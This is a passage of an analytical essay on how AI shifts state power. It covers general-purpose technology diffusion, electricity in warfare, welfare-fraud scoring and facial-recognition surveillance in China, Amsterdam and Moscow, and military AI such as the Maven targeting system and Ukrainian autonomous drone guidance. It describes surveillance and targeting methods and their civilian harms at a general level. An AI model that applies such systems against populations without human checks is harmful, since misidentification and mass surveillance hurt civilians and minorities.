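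Ding replies that he measures great powers by size and efficiency together, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85% of American output per head and 71% of total American output. These figures can't use the same prices, because Japan had about half of America's population, and at 85% of American output per head it would have produced only about 43% of the American total. The 71% probably reflects market exchange rates when the yen was very strong. Japan came close in efficiency, but how close it came in size depends on the exchange rate. Ding also grants that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall. Japan's experience is strong evidence against the leading-sector view, because it had the leading sectors and still fell back. It is weaker evidence for Ding's theory, because slow computerisation was only one of several things that went wrong.

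Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, objects that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will be general-purpose, so the theory is more useful for explaining the past than for guiding governments now. He also says it leaves out politics. Wei and her co-author Etel Solingen add that Ding never specifies which training institutions work, and risks inferring good institutions from good results. Ding concedes part of this. He says the institutions have changed, from mechanics' institutes with night lectures to computer science degrees, but have always served to widen the base of engineering skill. He also suggests that politics leads governments to neglect them, because the benefits of wide diffusion go to scattered people, while support for one favoured industry benefits a smaller and less varied group.

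Ding expects AI to change economic power first, gradually over decades, and military strength to follow from it. In the book he judged the United States better placed than China, because its AI engineers were spread more widely through the economy. He would be wrong if a country with few such engineers drew ahead of one with many, or if AI raised productivity across a whole economy within a few years. Counts of firms that use AI can't establish whether he is right, because a firm can buy a subscription without changing how anyone works.

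### Electricity and armed force, 1870 to 1945

*Engines of Power* extends the argument to war. Ding and Dafoe claim that a general-purpose technology strengthens armed forces directly, through many separate improvements to equipment, and indirectly, by raising what industry can produce. Both effects take a long time. Their case study is electricity, and the dates below come from their account.

| Date | In the economy | In armed forces |
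|---|---|---|
| 1870–71 | Practicable industrial dynamo (1871) | Prussia mobilises by telegraph; French searchlights at the siege of Paris |
| 1884–86 | Steam turbine generator; alternating-current motor | British navy already fires some guns electrically |
| 1899–1900 | Electric motors supply just under 5% of horsepower in US manufacturing | British fleet receives wireless telegraphy |
| 1904–05 | | Russian forces jam Japanese naval radio |
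| 1914–19 | Motors reach 55% of horsepower in US manufacturing (1919) | About half of Britain's battlefleet has centrally directed guns (1914) |
| 1920s–1938 | Electricity has its full effect on manufacturing productivity (1920s) | Germany fits its whole air force with radio (1938) |
| 1939–45 | US industry builds more than 250,000 aircraft | Radar; Allied jamming cuts the effectiveness of German anti-aircraft fire by an estimated 70 to 75% |

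Productivity gains came about fifty years after the dynamo. The jamming campaign, the clearest measurement of added military force in the series, came about seventy years after it. The economists Ristuccia and Solomou compared the use of electricity in five industrial countries and doubted that it raised productivity much, though later work using patent counts found a general improvement. The indirect route was already visible in the First World War. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

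Ding and Dafoe also use electricity to dispute the idea that commercial technology narrows military gaps. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, and its army trained scientists, tested equipment and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical company and relied on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments. In 1914, one of the two main Russian armies at Tannenberg had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans intercepted its marching orders and took 100,000 Russians prisoner in the battle. Russia's general backwardness might explain this, so Ding and Dafoe also look at its submarines, a narrow technology that needed fewer kinds of skill. The Russian navy came much closer to Britain's in submarines. It had 18 before the war, and the best were as good as any foreign design.

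The comparison is clever, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the electrical industry from that of general poverty. A poor country might produce one specialised weapon and still fail to produce anything that every regiment needs. Even the submarines depended on German engines, which stopped arriving when war broke out.

If AI follows the same timetable, counting from the advances in deep learning of the early 2010s, its largest military effects would come around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe accept that the lag may be shorter, since some evidence suggests that each new general-purpose technology has raised productivity sooner than the last. By their own dates, however, some military uses of electricity mattered in war before it had its full effect on factory productivity. Telegraphs helped Prussia win in 1870. In the First World War, radio intelligence did a great deal to defeat the U-boats,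 and British codebreakers exposed a German telegram that helped bring the United States into the war. So a few military uses can change the outcome of a war early, even if armed forces are broadly transformed only after industry is.

The theory would be wrong if a state with a weak AI industry kept pace with the leaders across many military uses at once, or if AI transformed armed forces in general long before civilian industry had absorbed it.

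### The dispute over speed since 2025

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) allow for a much faster change. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI agents turn capital into labour. A country once needed a large population to have a large workforce, but with capable agents it needs chips to run them on, so access to advanced chips may come to define a nation's power.

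Their military argument depends on AI that does AI research. One such system might do world-class research at 100 times human pace, and its owner might run 10,000 copies. Even if all this work sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The state that controlled the result might find a "superweapon", such as a means of locating every nuclear submarine, and could keep its lead for years or indefinitely. OpenAI considers a milder case in a paper on international security. If AI made undersea sensing improve ten times faster by 2030, navies would by 2040 face capabilities far beyond their planning and purchasing cycles.

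In this scenario, economic and military power would shift almost together, before any slow spread of AI through society. The scenario is hard to test because Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rival states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country a monopoly on power, so the absence of a monopoly could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that the sabotage worked. A better test would be whether automated research, once it exists, makes AI progress several times faster, and whether countries with more chips then grow faster than similar countries with fewer.

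The history of electricity is a reason to distrust lists of future superweapons. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar. Bradley Fiske, the US naval officer who did most to promote electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". These mistakes suggest that people will probably guess wrong about which application matters, although a superweapon could still arrive, as nuclear weapons did.

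Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations) says that AI's influence on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops, including whether it reaches superintelligence within three to five years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. The three researchers want governments to ask how testing could become faster, whereas others assume either that superintelligence will remove the obstacle or that it is permanent. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay two of them wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the case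 at greater length. It separates AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and argues that each moves at its own speed, with the largest economic and social effects taking decades.

On this account, no particular source of power has to change first. The earliest changes should come in organisations that can use AI without waiting for new rules or a new chain of command, and software firms are more likely to be able to do this than hospitals or ministries. If AI rapidly transformed heavily regulated work while the old institutions and procedures stayed in place, that would be strong evidence against the account.

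Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can do the work needed to adopt it. Electrification had to wait for engineers to redesign factories around the electric motor. AI can write software and plan new workflows, which might ease the skills bottleneck that Ding describes. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion. AI would help less with obstacles that don't come from a lack of engineering skill, such as a naval captain's resentment of taking orders by radio.

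The evidence on automated research is mixed. AI has made rapid progress on tasks where a machine can check the answer. Jim Mitre's Foreign Affairs essay *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) gives the example of a mathematician who used AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. But when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. That result applies to the models of mid-2026, and the researchers plan to repeat the trial as models improve. It matters for the tenfold speed-up in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which requires AI to choose good research questions as well as solve given ones.

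Mitre's Foreign Affairs essay, which the research organisation RAND summarised in December, combines parts of both positions. He expects AI to produce important discoveries quickly, mostly in private firms and universities, and knowledge of them to reach America's rivals quickly too. Washington therefore has little time to turn each discovery into a working capability. To do so, it needs what he calls a "conversion machine", meaning offices that can spot a relevant breakthrough, judge its uses, and build and deploy something before a rival does.

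Mitre discusses diffusion between countries, which can be fast because a published proof or method reaches other countries in a day. Diffusion within a country, which is Ding's subject, is slow because people have to reorganise their work. Both can be right, in which case a state could lose its lead in knowledge long before it had made much use of that knowledge.

According to Mitre, most of the relevant advances today are in cybersecurity, and biology, codebreaking and electronic warfare may follow. The first changes are therefore in or near military power, although Mann's definition of military power excludes cyberattacks that kill nobody. Mitre's argument would no longer be convincing if rivals regularly fielded new capabilities as soon as the United States did, however well the US government was organised, or if the country that made the discoveries kept its advantage without special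 arrangements for turning them into usable capabilities.

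## Surveillance and public administration since the 2010s

Governments also use AI on their own populations. The main obstacle there is usually the cost of finding out who people are, what they are entitled to and what they have done. Mann lists four older techniques that helped states do this: a centrally coordinated division of labour, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster transport and communication. States with better versions of these techniques had more infrastructural power, or reach, but the techniques did not necessarily change the relation between a state and its society.

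Officials have long read files, recognised faces and judged claims. AI software now does some of this work for millions of people at once, though often less well than a careful official.

### From a record to a decision

A city welfare office looking for people who claim benefits they are not owed might start by joining the benefit register, the tax file and the vehicle registry. These may spell a name differently or hold an old address, so software estimates how likely it is that two entries describe the same person and merges those above a threshold. Staff can then see in seconds information that once took several letters to other departments to obtain. However, an error in one register now also spreads to all the others.

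Next, a model trained on past investigations scores each claim, giving high scores to those that resemble claims in which inspectors found a problem. Suppose the staff can investigate 1,000 of 50,000 claims, and 2% of the claims contain a serious error. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 of these errors. If 6% of the 1,000 highest-scoring claims contain a serious error, they will find 60 with no extra staff. They will also investigate 940 people whose claims contain no serious error. If earlier inspectors looked hardest at immigrants, the model will probably direct staff to immigrants again.

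Facial recognition involves a similar trade-off. A neural network, the layered statistical model behind most modern AI, turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The software compares faces in a crowd with those on a watchlist, and the police choose how close a match must be to trigger an alert. A stricter setting reduces false alerts but misses more of the people the police are looking for. At a rate of one false alert per 1,000 faces, a camera that scans 50,000 passers-by will produce 50 false alerts, quite possibly more than the number of wanted people in the crowd.

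A language model can summarise a file, propose an outcome and draft the letter for an official to sign. This saves the official's time, which is the most expensive input, and at the extreme could remove the official altogether. Relying on these drafts also weakens the check that a signature is meant to provide. An official who must approve 200 drafts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

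AI generally makes it easier for states to monitor people than to act on what they find. Arrests, home visits and court hearings still take staff time, but stopping a payment does not, so welfare and tax offices can act on an AI-generated score more easily than the police can.

Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the state*, argue that these tools change what the state sees as well as how much it sees. The modern state developed alongside statistics. As it adopts AI, they write, it moves from variables to patterns, from rules to associations and from surveys to sensors. A census-taker asks every household the same questions, because officials have decided in advance that age and occupation matter. A neural network finds patterns that nobody specified in whatever data cameras and payment systems record. A claimant can read a rule about income limits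 and show that she falls below them, but it is much harder to dispute a decision based on her file's resemblance to other people's.

Törnberg and colleagues offer this as a research agenda, and think the change may alter what citizenship and democracy mean. In practice, governments have mixed the old and new ways of seeing. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) describe the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. It draws on cameras, biometric and medical records, utility data and even second-hand car databases. Yet investigators found that the police detained people based on simple rules, which bureaucracies have long used, rather than on machine learning.

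### Chinese police and facial recognition, 2013 to 2020

It is hard to establish whether such systems help a government control people, because police buy them where they expect trouble. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with data from China. It matches almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software. About 28,000 of the contracts came from police and other public security bodies. In one, signed in August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The paper combines these purchases with a database of 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020, each counted once and sorted by prefecture, the level of government below the province.

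Unrest led police to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the following quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both. The economists therefore looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather, reasoning that a thunderstorm affects whether crowds gather but has little to do with police budgets. This gave a larger estimate of about 0.38, but that figure depends on how a computer randomly divides the data. The median over 100 random divisions was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

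To test whether the software then reduced unrest, the researchers compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually favours protest. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had both AI and high-resolution cameras, its effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The finding about other public bodies makes it less likely that the results merely reflect well-run prefectures buying more software and also having fewer protests.

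The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the standard errors are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about a half. It may also be biased, because local weather predicted unrest well only when combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. If police forces with a lot of AI were also quicker to send out officers when protests broke out elsewhere, the estimate would include the effect of those officers as well as that of the software. Beraja and colleagues checked some related possibilities, including police hiring, past unrest and the career incentives of local leaders, and none explained the result.

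The purchases also affected the police and the suppliers. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs. In the two years after a firm won its first public security contract in a restive prefecture, it released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and many were for commercial customers. The state was therefore helping to develop the technology as well as buying it, partly by giving firms access to police data to train their models on.

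Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their results are also dated, because the data end in 2020 and cover facial recognition software, not systems that can read a case file or plan an investigation.

### The export of surveillance, 2008 to 2021

Firms with such contracts became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) later traced where surveillance AI went in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, using company announcements and news reports to compile 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese firms made 238 deals in 83 countries and American firms made 211 in 57. Together these were only 30% of the deals in those economies, so most deals had sellers from other countries, such as Germany or Israel.

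Autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to import Chinese surveillance AI, after allowing for their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology. American exports showed no such pattern. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference. Some American companies, beginning with Microsoft in 2018, refused to sell to certain customers, but this did not explain the difference either, because a smaller one already existed in earlier deals.

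The timing of purchases provides further evidence. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Their purchases did not rise in the years before or after, and mature democracies did not buy more when unrest was higher. However, the estimates are of borderline statistical significance, and the broad measure of unrest includes official investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

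Elections also became less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during periods of unrest. Beraja and colleagues think that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not conclude that the software caused the decline. They note that the same governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. Elections declined similarly where governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although this estimate is less precise. This suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality.

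They also report that of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that imported little. This is only weak evidence that the imports mattered, because if they made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

### Amsterdam, Moscow and the roadside camera

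Counts of deals do not show how governments use these systems. Sania and colleagues followed six systems from conception to use, relying mostly on audits, procurement notices and journalism that they examined in July and August 2025. One is a military targeting system, and the other five belong to police forces, a transport network and a welfare office.

Amsterdam's welfare department built a system called SlimmeCheck to identify benefit applications that might be fraudulent. While testing it and preparing for the pilot, the developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or who had a non-Western nationality. The city commissioned bias audits and found that the system also performed worse than the existing process. It then dismantled SlimmeCheck, the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally shut down. Sania and colleagues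 think that evaluation data made it easier for officials to abandon the project without losing face.

Moscow introduced a system called Sfera as a convenient way for metro passengers to pay with their faces. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle biometric data but exempts intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

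In Britain, 13 local police forces were using vans with live facial recognition. Evaluators from the University of Essex found that officers had wide discretion to decide when its use was proportionate and that procedures differed between deployments. Britain had no specific law on the technology, only a patchwork of recommendations.

The American state has gained reach through surveillance equipment built and owned by others. The largest network that Sania and colleagues examined consists of licence-plate cameras sold by Flock Safety, an American company, and operating in more than 6,000 cities. Flock's customers, many of them businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data they collect. Police officers who search the data must record a reason, but many write reasons too vague for an auditor to use. Informal sharing between private owners and the police has also given federal agencies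 a way around state laws that restrict access.

There is little public evidence of how often the software behind Sfera, the Xinjiang platform and the American cameras is wrong, or of whether it does better than the methods it replaced. Sania and colleagues found published pilot results for Amsterdam, the British vans and Sfera, but independent evaluations only for the first two. They cite a reported error rate of 10% for the military targeting system.

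### How to tell whether a state's reach has grown

Infrastructural power is a capacity, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They can infer it from a state's resources, such as revenue and staff, or from how evenly its offices and records cover its territory. They can also measure how many people comply with a particular decision, such as a new tax. Compliance is the measure closest to Mann's definition, but data on it are the hardest to get.

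Spending is the easiest measure of a state's reach to find, but it can be badly misleading. Western states greatly extended their reach in the period before 1914, yet their share of the economy was no higher at the end of it than at the start. AI could make spending an even worse measure. If software does a clerk's work for a tenth of the cost, a government's spending may fall while its reach grows.

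Counting software purchases has other problems. In China, such a count would have included cameras that had no detectable effect on unrest when police bought them without AI. Unrest also leads to purchases, so the places with the most software may well be those where the government has the least control.

The export data are even rougher. They include sales to private companies, and the contract value is known for only about 5% of deals. Mature democracies imported more surveillance AI than other countries, with an average of 18 deals each against fewer than nine, but the number of deals is a poor measure of how closely a state watches its people. A register of purchases would omit SlimmeCheck, which the city built itself, and might well list Sfera as a ticketing system.

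A better measure of capacity would assess how well an agency performs its task. A tax office could count the extra revenue from cases that the software selected, subtract what it later refunds on appeal, and compare the result with the revenue from cases that experienced inspectors chose. A welfare office would also need to count the people it wrongly refused, because the state is not carrying out its own decisions if it fails to pay people it has decided to support. Amsterdam compared its new system with the old one before adopting it, and so avoided assuming that the new software had increased its capacity.

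### Reach and despotic power

Mann distinguishes infrastructural power, a state's capacity to carry out its decisions throughout its territory, from despotic power, its freedom to act without negotiating with organised groups in society. If he is right that the two vary independently, AI should increase the reach of many kinds of government without making all of them freer to ignore those groups.

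The export study is broadly consistent with this. Mature democracies also imported Chinese surveillance AI, and Beraja and colleagues found no erosion of elections there. China itself is harder to classify. Its government was despotic long before its police bought facial recognition, and the software did not free it from any parliamentary constraint. But where people cannot vote officials out, protest is one of the few ways to make officials negotiate. Mann's definition of despotic power considers only routine, institutionalised negotiation, so strictly speaking that power has not changed. In practice, officials who face fewer protests have less reason to give way.

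Sania and colleagues come closer to disputing Mann's separation of despotic from infrastructural power. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same features in both. This is partly because they count joining databases as one such feature. A tax office that fills in people's returns also joins databases, and it would be surprising if democracies lacked this kind of infrastructural power. The researchers also looked for features that enable authoritarianism and left those that restrain it for later research, so their method could not have shown that a democracy's courts or councils outweigh the risk.

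The more troubling evidence shows checks on officials disappearing. Examples include the exemption in Russia's biometric law and, in a democracy, the vague search records and the route around state law in the United States. In each case, officials can do something to a person that they would previously have had to justify to someone else. Democratic institutions made it possible to stop a system, but only Amsterdam formally dismantled one, while the British and American networks were still growing.

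Both cases also fit Mann's warning that greater state reach makes despotic treatment of minorities more likely, although the consequences differed enormously. In Amsterdam, the software wrongly suspected a disproportionate number of foreigners, and the city stopped using it after finding this out. In Xinjiang, police connected cameras to algorithms designed to detect Uyghurs and used the platform in a campaign of mass detention.

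Independence can later be lost. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) points out that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. In Moscow, for example, the cameras, the payment accounts and the link between a face and a name were already in place, so the police needed only access to them. A democracy that builds a similar system for good reasons relies on every later government to deny the police access to it.

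A state's reach can also grow faster than its control over its own systems. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a state's ability to govern with digital systems from its ability to govern the systems themselves. A regulator can order a supplier to explain how a model reaches its decisions but still be unable to tell whether the explanation is accurate. The paper argues that the problem is worst in poorer countries, where the infrastructure often belongs to foreign companies with far more engineers and lawyers than the regulator has. A ministry in that position may know more about its citizens than ever before but be unable to find out why its software refused someone a pension.

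## AI in armed forces since 2017

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, a remark that British strategists still cited in 2024 in the Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy*. The Pentagon set up Project Maven the same year. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes it as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and nobody ever saw some of it. By 2022 a single analyst would have needed 85 years to review one day's images from one commercial satellite company, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

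Google, the first big contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it, and over the next eight years the search tool grew into a system for running an air campaign. Meanwhile, Ukraine and Russia put AI on the weapons themselves.

### Finding targets

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines many sources of intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models examine live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, which an analyst confirms or rejects. On the same screen, an operator can then compare the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Officers used to transfer this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first ran Maven, says his people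 spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Analysts can question it in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The largest test so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS estimates was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These totals also reflect the number of aircraft and missiles in the region. In April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the software.

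Estimates of how much labour Maven saves vary widely. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. An anonymous American intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed a much larger saving. According to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, he said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, which would be 650 to 1,300 times less labour.

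These figures measure different things, and several come from people who sold or ran the system. They all measure speed or staff numbers, and a targeting cell could work much faster without becoming more accurate.

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare gives more than 170 dead. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than the new technology. Both accounts can be true, because an out-of-date map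 is a human error that the check before a strike is meant to catch. But a force that attacks 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time to check whether the information on each building is current, even with many teams working in parallel. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's algorithms had reduced civilian harm since the US military first used them in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In 2019, during the raid that killed the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A survivor, who lost an arm, said the three were friends driving home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected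 his claim. Because the number of strikes that relied on Maven remains secret, outsiders cannot calculate whether it made such mistakes more or less common.

Israel also generates targets with software. Its Habsora system, according to Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026), lists buildings whose destruction would put pressure on civilians, including residential towers, universities and banks. If so, the main danger comes from people choosing a very broad definition of a target, which the software lets them apply at scale, rather than from misidentification.

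### Guiding a drone after the signal has gone

In Ukraine, the most common weapon of this kind is a small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Jamming can break the radio link before the drone reaches its target, so Ukrainian firms sell a small module with a chip, software and sometimes its own camera. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. The software then finds the same object in each new image and adjusts the motors to keep the drone flying towards it, even if the pilot loses the video.

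CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It puts the hit rate for drones at 10 to 20% without AI guidance and 70 to 80% with it. These rates imply that a crew needs an average of five to ten drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than 1.5 with it, which is consistent with the paper's finding that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The numbers come from people who use or sell these weapons, and a hit can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

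The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that one company sells its module for $50 to $100. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Such short training matters as much as the hit rate for an army that lacks people, because it can turn ordinary recruits into drone crews.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By September 2026, successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, according to *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry gives only the ratio, so AI-guided strikes may still be a modest share of all strikes. It had just tested products from seven companies, six of which passed. To pass, a drone had to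 fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, in at least two of three attempts.

The ministry says that a human still makes the decision to strike. This is clear when a pilot marks one vehicle on a screen, but less clear with Ukraine's Hornet drones. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that crews can launch hundreds of Hornets towards an area more than 100 miles away, where the software looks for Russian military vehicles. A person chooses the area and the type of target, and the drone selects the individual vehicle. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or the drone's own side.

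Russia also has autonomously guided drones. It struck Kyiv with them on 2 December 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, and some of its designs can find and attack targets without an operator. Autonomy has advanced more slowly on the ground. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and in April President Zelenskyy announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. But soldiers often steer these "unmanned" machines remotely from a safer place. In December, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a brigade had tried AI navigation on a ground robot in combat, which the Ukrainian outlet called a world first.

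### Planning strikes and supplying a long war

Staff officers also use Maven to decide how to attack. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises press reports that Maven recommends a weapon for each target, based on stocks and past results against similar targets, and assesses the legal grounds for the strike. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that advanced AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. If planning is that fast, a force can strike again before its opponent has repaired the damage.

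AI has done much less for supply. In Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the department was very good at tactical uses but not at connecting its data on logistics, procurement and suppliers, which it needs to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. Companies that the military does not control hold much of this data. Another official said that computing power was one of the department's biggest problems, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

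The faster strikes have not won the war either. O'Connor, citing Axios, writes that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told Newsweek that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. American forces had already found in earlier wars, without AI, that destroying most of their listed targets might not make an opponent give in.

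### Whether weak states catch up

Horowitz expected military gaps to narrow if commercial firms kept leading AI development. The guidance module is close to the kind of early success his adoption-capacity theory predicts, because it is cheap and fits a weapon that crews already fly. Ukrainian engineers start from open-source image-recognition models and train small versions that run on inexpensive chips. They have also built a network of listening stations, at about $500 each, that recognises drones by sound. The network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres, and The Decoder, citing CSIS, gives its false alarm rate as 1.6%.

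Armed forces that buy parts off the shelf risk being cut off by the supplier's government. The Chinese company DJI held more than 90% of the world's consumer drone market in 2024, according to *When stars align* (2025) from the European Union's security research institute, EUISS, and China has banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine. Some parts still get through such bans, however. Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in a new Russian strike drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*.

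Data is harder to buy. Recognition software gets worse as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so it needs a constant supply of new footage from the front. Ukraine and Russia have this footage because they are at war. A poor country at peace could order the same module but would be unable to keep it accurate. The American system needs still more data. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, including satellites and radar that few states own. The system is also of little use to a government that has too few missiles to strike the targets it identifies.

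On this evidence, AI has narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger militaries in defence near a front line, where a weaker army can now inflict heavy losses on an advancing force. It has probably widened the gap in long-range attack, where the strongest military added software to an arsenal that no other state had. This is consistent with Ding and Dafoe's view that a state needs a broad industrial base to keep up across many military uses, because Ukraine has kept up in only a few, much as the Russian navy did with submarines before 1914.

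### Defence money outside the United States and China

Middle powers are spending heavily to keep up. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego 2026), a Chatham House paper, reports that EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier. By some estimates, venture-backed investment in European dual-use (civilian and military) AI rose by around 80% between 2024 and 2025. Germany's Helsing and Portugal's Tekever, two of the continent's most valuable start-ups, now work mainly on military AI. South Korea has brought its large industrial groups and technology firms into arms production, and Turkey and Ukraine export drones and the expertise to use them.

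Bego thinks military orders could make the AI industry less lopsided, because they give young companies the customers and capital they lack, as they once did in Silicon Valley. Her best example is Israel, whose AI industry ranks seventh in the world on one index, though its economy is only 29th. But Israel's position took decades to build and depends on conscripts who leave the army with technical training, which few other countries could copy quickly.

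Investment in defence technology in the United States is still about three times that of all European NATO members together, and European firms struggle to raise the larger sums they need as they grow. EUISS finds that EU spending on defence research has not kept pace with equipment purchases, which suggests that much of the new money is buying existing designs. Britain has promised to double its investment in autonomous systems to £4 billion over the current parliament, according to the UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, reports that the army has spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones; Ukraine was building millions of drones two years earlier.

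Segal doubts that middle powers can catch up if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of computing power and capital. His doubt applies more to systems like Maven, which use a frontier language model, than to drone guidance, which runs on a cheap chip. Middle powers can therefore buy considerable battlefield strength without closing the overall gap in AI.

### Nuclear deterrence

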